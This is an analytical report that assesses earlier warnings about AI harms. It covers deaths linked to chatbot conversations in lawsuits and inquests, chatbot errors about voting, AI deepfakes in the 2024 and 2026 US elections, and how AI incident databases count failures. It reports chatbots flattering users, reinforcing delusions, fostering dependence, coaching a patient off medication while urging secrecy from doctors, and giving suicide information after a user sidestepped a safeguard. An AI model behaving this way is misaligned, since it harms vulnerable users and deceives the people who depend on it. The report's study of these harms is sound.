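The man with bromide poisoning recovered, but other people have died after long conversations with chatbots. Gary Marcus had forecast such a death before ChatGPT existed. In December 2022 Wired published his prediction that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot, perhaps because someone followed its bad advice or because it broke someone's heart. Unlike the other early warnings, his specified a year and an event that anyone could recognise.

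### Marcus's forecast and the Belgian case

Marcus wrote the passage in August 2022. He later said he was worried because language models aren't reliable or truthful and don't understand human psychology, yet a great many people, some of them unwell, were starting to take their output seriously. He also expected that nobody would be able to prove what caused such a death.

In March 2023, a Belgian widow told the press that her husband, a man in his thirties with severe anxiety about climate change, had killed himself after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza. Eliza was a character on an app named Chai and ran on GPT-J, an open-source model unrelated to ChatGPT. In the man's last conversation with Eliza, the chatbot asked why he hadn't acted on his wish to die earlier, and it didn't urge him to get help. His widow and his therapist both thought the chatbot was partly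 responsible.

Accounts differ on the chatbot's role in the man's death. Calcalist's *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023) reports that he "was convinced to sacrifice himself" so that the chatbot would save humanity. In the translation Marcus published, the man brought up the sacrifice himself. The difference matters because a chatbot that goes along with a sick man's idea has failed him badly, but it has not given him the idea.

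Marcus's forecast of a death publicly tied to a chatbot came true as worded, and *A few dark words about chatbots and death* fairly calls it "on-target". A newspaper report of a family's belief that a chatbot was involved is enough to meet that wording. Showing that the chatbot caused the death requires showing that the person would otherwise have lived. The widow was sure of that, but Marcus wrote at the time that causality could not be fully established and that the chatbot was "certainly not" wholly responsible.

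The weaker test also made the forecast easier to fulfil than it sounds. Among millions of chatbot users, some will die by suicide, and one family and one reporter are enough to publicly link a death to a chatbot. Marcus still deserves credit for the timing, since few people used chatbots when he wrote.

He made a bolder prediction in April 2023, when he said he expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", but gave no date. The public record now contains dozens of lawsuits, some about people who survived, so the number of documented deaths has not reached the hundreds.

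### What courts and coroners have decided

Most of what is publicly known about these deaths comes from legal complaints, in which families set out their case against a company. A complaint may quote real chat logs, but the family's lawyers choose the quotations, and the claims are still untested when news outlets report them. No court is publicly known to have found an AI company liable for a user's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that families in San Francisco were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

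The first major case involved Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to one of them, and his mother sued that October. The company denied her allegations and, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was "not prepared" to accept that argument at that early stage and let the case continue.

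The case never reached a verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle with families in four states on undisclosed terms. A settlement is poor evidence of whether a chatbot caused a death, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or because it expects to win but wants to avoid months of testimony about a child's death.

By then OpenAI had become the main defendant. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued over his suicide that April. Seven more suits against the company followed in November. The newest suits include one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in Lebanon in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's statement that police had identified his long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. If the police report contains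 that finding, it is one of the strongest official statements about any of these deaths, but so far the family is the only source for it.

| Death | What has happened in court or at an inquest | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Settled in January 2026 | Whether the chatbot contributed |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Lawsuit pending | Nearly everything except the existence of the chats |
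| Suzanne Adams and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | A judge let a second lawsuit go ahead | Whether ChatGPT caused either death |
| Luca Walker, 2025 | An English inquest recorded suicide | Whether he would have lived without the chatbot |
| Bowen Wan, 2026 | A medical examiner recorded a death from epilepsy | Whether ChatGPT's advice led to it |
| Mathias Habib, 2026 | Lawsuit pending | What the police concluded |

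Soelberg, a former tech worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in a state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, without deciding whether ChatGPT caused either death. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is a separate question from whether it caused the son's.

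An inquest comes closer to a finding because a coroner hears evidence from people who don't work for either side. In March 2026, at the inquest into the death of Luca Walker, an English teenager, a detective testified that Walker had asked ChatGPT about ways to end his life the night before he died. According to Patient Safety Learning, the chatbot suggested that he contact a helpline but gave him the information after he sidestepped the suggestion. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said ChatGPT had expressed some concern about the questions, "but it certainly doesn't stop the conversation", as Bridgehead Communications quotes from the Guardian. He recorded the death as suicide, according to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*. The inquest therefore heard police evidence that a safeguard failed, but it did not establish what would have happened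 if the safeguard had worked.

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and mentioned at least six deaths, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Their lawsuits may not reflect eight independent investigations. The states share the same lawyers, and the complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. No court has established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

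### How the conversations went

Most of the families describe a chatbot that agreed with someone it should have contradicted, or that became a substitute for the people around them. Few of these cases center on a factual error by the chatbot. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or unwell.

Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of their training. Developers tune their models to be helpful and positive, which works well for ordinary requests such as recipes. The model also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if a user has spent hours describing a plot against him, it will tend to treat the plot as real. The user feels understood and comes back, and may spend less time with anyone who would tell him he is wrong. Developers add safeguards, such as a prompt to call a helpline, but OpenAI acknowledged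 after the Raines sued that these can become less reliable in long conversations.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework questions in September 2024. By the following March, he was telling it that it was his only friend, except perhaps for his brother, who he said didn't really know him. The chatbot answered that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes it as adding, "But me? I’ve seen it all". The chatbot then assured him that it was still his friend. A kind adult might have suggested that he talk to his brother.

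The complaint over the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in late 2025, allows a rough comparison of ChatGPT's replies before and after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. When Gordon wrote "I love you" in 2023, ChatGPT replied "thank you!" In 2025, it said it loved him too, "Truly, fully, in all the ways I know how". These details come from an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. The difference is large, although the comparison isn't controlled, since Gordon's own messages had surely changed too.

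His mother alleges that he repeatedly said he wanted to live and that he worried about depending on the chatbot. She says it gave him a helpline number once and reassured him that he was in no danger. It also suggested that the suicides he had read about, such as Raine's, might be fake. That is one of the few false factual claims in these cases, and he had no real reason to accept it except that he trusted the chatbot. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes the complaint, which accuses OpenAI of designing the model to foster "unhealthy dependencies". OpenAI called the death tragic and said it was reviewing the filing.

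The chatbot allegedly strengthened a delusion Soelberg already had. His estate's complaint claims ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother had tried to kill him. The complaint also says he was divorced, had a history of alcohol abuse, and was "more than ready to believe" all this.

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her death led to no lawsuit. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" on her laptop. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents and best friend had not known how bad things were, and that her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The chatbot did mention that she should seek more help. Her case suggests that a chatbot can be involved in a suicide without encouraging it, by giving someone a place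 to confide where nobody can act on what they say.

Other cases fit the pattern less well. Habib had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. His family traces the trouble to the last few months, when he started reading the Stoics and, they allege, the chatbot led him from there to nihilism. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Both words are harmless and would appear in any discussion of Greek ethics. The evidence in Walker's inquest concerned a single night and a chatbot that gave out information it should have withheld.

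Researchers would like to study the mechanism directly, but the companies hold the data. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes a team that instead had chatbots play the users, based on 18 publicly reported cases in which someone's condition got worse. Pat Pataranutaporn, a co-author, called it a first step in the absence of better data. A simulation like this can show which replies a model tends to give to a person in distress, but not how those replies affect a real person. The cases are also a skewed sample, because they became public only after something had gone wrong.

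### The companies' replies

In its response to the Raines, OpenAI said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims are relevant to what caused his death, and both could be true despite the worst lines in the transcript, since the conversations spanned seven months. The company also argued that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using the product for self-harm. This argument may help OpenAI in court, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because terms of use are very unlikely to restrain a suicidal 16-year-old.

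OpenAI banned the attacker's account months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but didn't tell the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company, facing lawsuits over this, argued that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. That position is easier to defend for a general tool than for one that people use as a therapist, and OpenAI's own figures show that many people turn to its chatbot at their worst moments.

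### What OpenAI's figure counts

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that in any given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR multiplied this by ChatGPT's claimed 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week.

The figure of 1.35 million is a weekly count of people based on what they type to ChatGPT, and it doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT has harmed. Most of them presumably felt that way before they opened the app. The figure also doesn't measure what happened next, so it would be the same if the chatbot had persuaded all of them to call a friend. Multiplying it by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in more than one week.

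The quality of ChatGPT's replies matters greatly at this scale, because even if it responded well to 99% of these people, it would still fail about 13,500 of them every week.

The best argument against reading much into the deaths is that, among hundreds of millions of users, some would by chance die by suicide soon after using a chatbot. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is roughly the world average, there would be 90,000 suicides a year among 900 million users, or about 1,700 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. These coincidences would be especially frequent among the young, for whom suicide is a leading cause of death. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) ranks it second among causes of death for Americans aged 10 to 34 and eleventh for all ages.

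The fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying is almost no evidence that it contributed to the death. The families' cases also rest on transcripts of the conversations. A reader of Marcus's newsletter asked what the Belgian chatbot had done that Goethe hadn't when he published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel that allegedly set off a wave of suicides. One answer is that the chatbot, unlike a novel, wrote its reply to a particular man whose messages showed that he wanted to die. If a friend had sent him the same reply, people would ask what part the friend played in his death without first requiring statistics on whether friendship raises the risk of suicide.

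Still, transcripts can show that a reply was dreadful without showing that it changed the outcome, and they can't show the total effect of chatbots on suicide. Under the same assumptions, a 1% increase in the suicide rate among chatbot users would mean 900 additional deaths a year, many more than all the publicly known cases. If chatbots instead lowered the rate by 1%, they would save as many people, hardly any of whom would make the news. National suicide statistics vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so neither effect would be detectable in them. Publicly linked deaths have clearly become more numerous since 2023, but the number that chatbots have caused "cannot be scored".

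### Overtrust, or another failure

Incidents in courts and newsrooms suggest that we can test for overtrust by asking whether checking the output would have prevented the harm. A lawyer, for example, can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. The test is hard to apply to Adam Raine's death, because he could not have looked up whether ChatGPT was his friend.

Some deaths do pass the test, and the clearest is Bowen Wan's, if the allegations are right. She was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, and she feared that her medicine was making her slow in job interviews. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), ChatGPT first told her to involve a doctor but then drew up a schedule for stopping the medicine altogether. When she described confusion and missing time, it said her brain was adjusting. The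 day before her estimated death, it called a pain in her head "not dangerous". Her neurologist told The New York Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

This is the bad advice that Marcus forecast, and any doctor could have corrected it. Attachment played a part here too. Wan sent ChatGPT 10,761 messages in September 2025, about 360 a day, and the complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the family's main legal argument. The lawyers say OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit that users can't override, so the company could have given medication the same protection.

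A 76-year-old man in New Jersey believed that one of Meta's chatbots, with which he had been having a romantic conversation, was a real woman. The chatbot had repeatedly told him so and had given him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying for a train to meet her, and he died of his injuries. He had been having episodes of confusion, and his family had tried to stop him from going.

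The delusion cases are harder to classify. Soelberg believed a chatbot's false statements, which looks like overtrust, but the chatbot was largely restating his own beliefs more articulately. As with the police in Birmingham, this isn't quite automation bias. An accurate chatbot would have had to contradict him, and he might then have stopped using it.

The word "overtrust" can be stretched to cover all of these cases. Someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist is relying on it more than its reliability warrants, and Marcus made roughly this point about the Belgian case. Critics had also predicted part of this in 2021. Bender and colleagues argued that readers imagine a person behind fluent text, and the DeepMind team listed overreliance on humanlike systems as a risk. The Raine and Gordon cases illustrate that risk much better than any case of a lawyer submitting a fake citation.

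When the warning is stretched to cover these deaths, it becomes less useful because it no longer points to a remedy. Checking sources and reducing hallucinations would have done little for most of these people. This report therefore rates the warning "shifted" for the fatal cases, since the alleged harm came more from sycophancy and attachment than from false facts.

The remedy for sycophancy is to build less agreeable models, and OpenAI says it has done so. It removed GPT-4o, which critics had called overly agreeable, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's estimated death. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that many of the states' allegations may date from before then. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports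 that the company has promised to keep improving its safeguards.

Retiring one model can't fully solve the problem, though. On 30 March 2026, more than six weeks after GPT-4o was retired, Habib asked ChatGPT about ending his life, according to his family.

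## False information for voters

Marcus's forecast of a death linked to a chatbot came true within months of being published. In May 2023 he gave a US Senate subcommittee a much broader warning. In his testimony, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he said that AI would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, that outsiders would use them to affect American elections, and that "Democracy itself is threatened."

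In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. It linked this risk to generative AI and to elections in which almost three billion people were due to vote. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, according to IISD, so it measured how worried those experts were.

Some people expected AI to have less effect on elections. Schneidman (2023), in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*, called AI "an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause". In August 2024, Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted in IVN's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that the effects would be "less significant than feared".

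The Forum's warning covered the two years to January 2026, but it set no threshold for a "severe" risk, which could mean anything from a stolen election to a nastier public debate. It also combined chatbots misleading voters by accident with people using AI to deceive voters on purpose, and these two dangers need different evidence.

### What chatbots told voters

In January 2024 more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that 51% of the 130 answers were judged inaccurate by most of their graders. GPT-4 did best, with about one wrong answer in five. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which is illegal everywhere in the United States.

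All five models got voter registration in Nevada wrong. Four gave a deadline weeks before the election, although the state lets people register on election day. Nevada's secretary of state, who helped with the grading, said that anyone who relied on such an answer close to the election would never have voted. That assumes the person believed the chatbot and gave up, which the test couldn't show.

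The sample was small, and the testers reached the models through interfaces meant for software developers. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, which mostly sent people to official sources. But CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote* describes similar errors in the ordinary chatbot later that year. ChatGPT said North Carolina would accept a mailed ballot up to three days after election day if it was postmarked in time, but the ballot had to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day.

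Researchers ran several larger tests before the midterm elections of November 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* covers two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of six models on questions about voting in ten states. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots and search tools by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, ran two tests, one described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) and the other in AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

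| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | Most graders called the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
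| Forum AI, before the midterms | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 13.9% |

Chatbots have probably become more accurate about voting since 2024, when the experts tested models that often relied on old training data, but the improvement can't be measured from the table. IFPG also found clear factual errors in only 5.1% of answers across all its election questions, including those about candidates. Forum AI's figure from about the same time is nearly eight times as high. A difference that large must come mainly from which questions were asked and how strictly the answers were graded.

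The 0% should also be read with caution. States United covered six states in its first round and three in its second. Partway through the second round, Google replaced many of its written answers on elections with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept answering in full and made no verifiable errors, but 89% of its answers about who was running for governor omitted declared candidates.

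De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average. All six models gave complete and accurate answers less often in Spanish. The choice of states is less likely to explain this gap, because the researchers asked the same questions in both languages.

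Chatbots did much better with well-known falsehoods. In the 2024 test, every grader rated all five models accurate on only one question, which came from a user who believed the 2020 election was stolen. Two years later, the Brennan Center, a non-profit that works on voting rights, pressed six chatbots to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud, and all six refused. But according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), 32.5% of the answers in that study contained a factual error.

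Developers presumably prepared their models for the stolen-election claim because it was well known. Few people outside a state know its deadline for requesting a mail ballot, but a voter is more likely to lose her vote by getting that deadline wrong than by believing the claim. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave Forum AI's researchers 3 November, election day, as Pennsylvania's deadline. The real deadline was a week earlier.

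### Has anyone lost a vote?

None of these tests identifies a voter who missed an election because of a chatbot. The closest report comes from New York in 2024, when the state's attorney general, Letitia James, warned that several chatbots had given her staff false voting information. According to one, a Brooklyn voter could use any early voting site in the borough, but the city assigns each voter a particular one. Newsday's *AG James* reports that her office "also received calls from voters" but doesn't describe what had happened to them.

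People use chatbots to prepare for elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. According to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, 40% said they trusted it on when, where and how to vote.

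IFPG judged that 5.9% of the answers about voting procedures could mislead someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a step. Suppose 10 million people each asked one such question and 1% of those who got a misleading answer lost their vote as a result. That would be 5,900 lost votes, or about 14 in each congressional district. The 10 million and the 1% are invented, but the example shows how thousands of people could lose their votes without any election office noticing.

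Voters may not notice that a chatbot has misled them. Someone who misses a deadline will probably blame herself. The number of people whom chatbots have misled about voting therefore "cannot be scored". Election offices could start to find out by asking everyone who requests a ballot too late, or goes to the wrong polling place, where they got their information.

Marcus had also warned that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions". NPR tested openly requested advice instead, asking five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five refused at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry, four listed candidates who matched the user's stated politics. Voters who ask for such a list may not know that campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat.

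### Deliberate deception in 2024

The 2024 election year began with an incident much like the ones people had feared. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to "save your vote" for November. A political operative later admitted commissioning the calls. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

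McIsaac's forecast held up well. More than 60 countries voted that year, and afterwards the Munich Security Conference, a forum on defence and foreign policy, described the impact of AI disinformation as negligible. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* reached a similar conclusion about the United States, where the worst scenarios, such as AI-assisted attacks on election systems, "did not come to pass". The Knight First Amendment Institute published a review of the evidence titled *Don't Panic Yet*.

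These assessments carry some weight because two of the organisations did not seem inclined to play down the danger. The Brennan Center had published detailed warnings about AI before the election, and both it and the Munich conference said afterwards that they expected the danger to increase.

### The 2026 midterms

In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* repeated the warning, and this time campaigns used far more AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads. Spending on these ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate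 in Texas, defacing a Bible.

Both men won. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democrats won nationally by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted. Many of the ads were too absurd to fool anyone, and strategists from both parties said in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that the ads had not been memorable or decisive.

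Election results are a poor test of whether an advertisement worked, though, because nobody knows how the candidate would have done without it. Ken Paxton's results could be cited as evidence that AI ads work or that they fail. His campaign made the Bible video, and he lost to Talarico in November. But earlier in the year he had won the Republican primary, in which an AI ad on his side showed his rival dancing with a Democrat.

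Covert foreign campaigns did little better. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from one another, according to the research firm Graphika. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French elections at once. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot did repeat one false story when NewsGuard asked about it. In late October a video, probably altered with AI, appeared to show a former student accusing Talarico of sexual misconduct. AFP tested the tools again after fact-checkers had debunked the claim, and they then cited the fact-checkers. The tools rejected old election lies but repeated a new one until it was debunked, which is a serious weakness in the last days of a campaign.

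### Why the forecast missed

One explanation is that deceiving voters was already cheap. Whoever wanted a fake Biden could have hired an impersonator, so the $1 AI recording saved a little money and time. Spending on the 2026 ads supports this explanation. If campaigns spent $187 million on 300 ads, the average was over $600,000 each. AI makes the video cheaper to produce, but most of that money presumably went to airtime, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

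The Munich Security Conference gives some of the credit to laws and to the companies' own restrictions. In 2024 Copilot and Gemini refused to answer CBS's questions about voting, which kept them from giving wrong answers. Restrictions explain much less about deliberate fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every image, video and audio tool the Brennan Center tested in 2026 produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. One tool replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back on request.

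Weak demand fits the 2026 record better. Foreign operators could produce hundreds of thousands of posts but couldn't make real people read them. The paid ads did reach voters, but some voters dismissed them as slop. A programmer in Texas told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall the content of any of the ads.

It remains possible that AI changed votes and nobody could measure it. If false ads took half a percentage point from a candidate who won by six, the effect would not be visible in the result. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the ads had no effect, but it doesn't justify the original warning, because a threat to democracy itself should be visible without a statistical model.

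The warning that AI deception would disrupt elections is therefore classed as "contained". The fakes existed, but intelligence agencies, academics, companies and reporters searched hard for serious effects and found little. The search was probably less thorough in 2026 than in 2024 because the US government had cut back its election protection teams in 2025. Some operations may still come to light.

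Smaller effects on close races "cannot be scored", and neither can damage to public trust. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that election results can't show the slow loss of trust. After the midterms, 61% of Americans said they were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. Both the fakes and three years of warnings about them may have contributed to that concern.

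The midterms strengthen the verdict of "contained", because spending on AI ads had grown more than 3,000-fold and the results still matched the polls. But the midterms were a landslide, and false ads are less likely to change the outcome of a landslide than of a close race. A close presidential race in 2028 would be a much harder test, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, predicts that by then voters "will not be able to tell the difference" between AI ads and real ones.

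## What general incident databases record, and whether failures moved elsewhere

Nobody can count the voters or patients who believed a chatbot's mistakes, but several databases collect AI failures of every kind and may show which kinds are growing. Perhaps most of the harm came from other problems, such as fraud, rather than from the false text that the critics of 2021 worried people would believe. To judge that, it helps to know how an event gets into a database.

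### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough for the event to be included, and whether the AI caused harm or nearly did. They merge all reports of one event into a single numbered entry, so a crash that forty newspapers covered counts once.

The AI Incident Database defines incidents broadly. Its three examples are a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Only the last involves trusting a machine too much, and none involves a chatbot.

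One of the database's two incident editors, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 of its roughly 1,600 incidents, so its contents depend heavily on what he searches for. In mid-2026, for example, he noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries he added between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

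The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar but automated monitor, which collects news in many languages and groups articles about the same event. It counts both incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it might. The OECD lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's total. AI also writes the reasons for the labels. For example, the reason given for labelling an attack on industrial control systems an incident is that the use of AI "directly led to significant harm". The list also includes a warning from China's minister of state security about AI threats, which would be unlikely to meet the AI Incident Database's requirement of harm or near harm.

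The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk, cause and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, a rise in incidents that appears in both sources counts as only one piece of evidence.

The AI Incident Database lumps very different technologies together, so its incidents need sorting. Volunteers and researchers had not kept up with that work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents at the time had labels from a detailed scheme that separates, for instance, physical injury from financial loss, and actual harm from possible harm.

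The automatic labels are rough. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models independently classified the same ten incidents. The team scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two experts scored only 0.31 with each other on the severity of harm. Four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final verdict on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act less than chance would predict.

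After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the experts on every measure. But this test used the same ten incidents that the team had used to improve the instructions, so the model still needs testing on new incidents, which the team plans to do.

### A rising total

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, takes its main count from the AI Incident Database, which lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025.

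The AI Incident Database also publishes its additions every three months. It added 101 entries between August and October 2025, according to Atherton, then 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 between May and July 2026.

That last jump mostly reflects the editors' work, not a surge in AI failures. Only 56 of the 148 entries have incident dates within those three months. Another 41 date from 2025, and a couple go back to 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that late additions also change the yearly totals. The 41 entries from 2025 alone would raise that year's count by 11%.

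Even a complete collection of news reports would miss most of what happens. Atherton calls the database's work "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". He also told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that part of the rise comes from journalists paying more attention to AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more coverage. That could mean that AI is becoming safer, or that the press is writing much more about AI investment and new products.

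The AI Incident Database counts incidents, while a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey measured the share of organisations reporting them. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the business leaders surveyed said their organisation had had an AI incident. That share stayed the same in a year when the database's count rose by more than half.

Stanford HAI adds that the affected organisations had more incidents each, citing a rise in the share with three to five from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. If the remaining organisations (28% in 2024 and 21% in 2025) had more than five each, the average may not have risen. The survey can only include incidents that managers knew about, and it covers harm to organisations better than harm to people using a chatbot at home.

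### What the recent entries are about

Atherton sorted the two latest batches by theme. He gave no counts for the batch before them, so the November to January figures below are approximate counts from its list of titles.

| Kind of incident | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Feb–Apr 2026 | May–Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scams and similar fraud | about 28 | 22 | 27 |
| False or unreliable material in courts, policy papers, news and other formal records | about 8 | 10 | 19 |
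| Chatbot harm to vulnerable people, and help with violence | about 4 | 9 | 11 |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | about 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Everything else | about 65 | 56 | 80 |
| All new entries | 108 | 109 | 148 |

"Everything else" includes fake political videos, sexual deepfakes, robotaxi accidents and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

Fraud is the largest single group in each batch. In a typical case, criminals make a video in which a well-known politician or doctor seems to recommend an investment or a cure, pay a social network to show it, and collect money from people who respond. Atherton calls this "a default business model". Victims range from 5,000 Swedish investors, who lost 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million), to a man in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to an imitation of a relative's voice. Each case is one entry, so the number of entries is a poor measure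 of harm.

A deepfake scam, like a lawyer's fake citation, works by getting someone to believe something false. But in the scam, the AI tool does what its user wants, and the victim usually doesn't know AI is involved, so she isn't relying on its accuracy. Better models would make this problem worse because they produce more convincing fakes. The DeepMind team listed fraud among its anticipated risks in 2021, so a shift towards fraud would not mean the critics had missed it.

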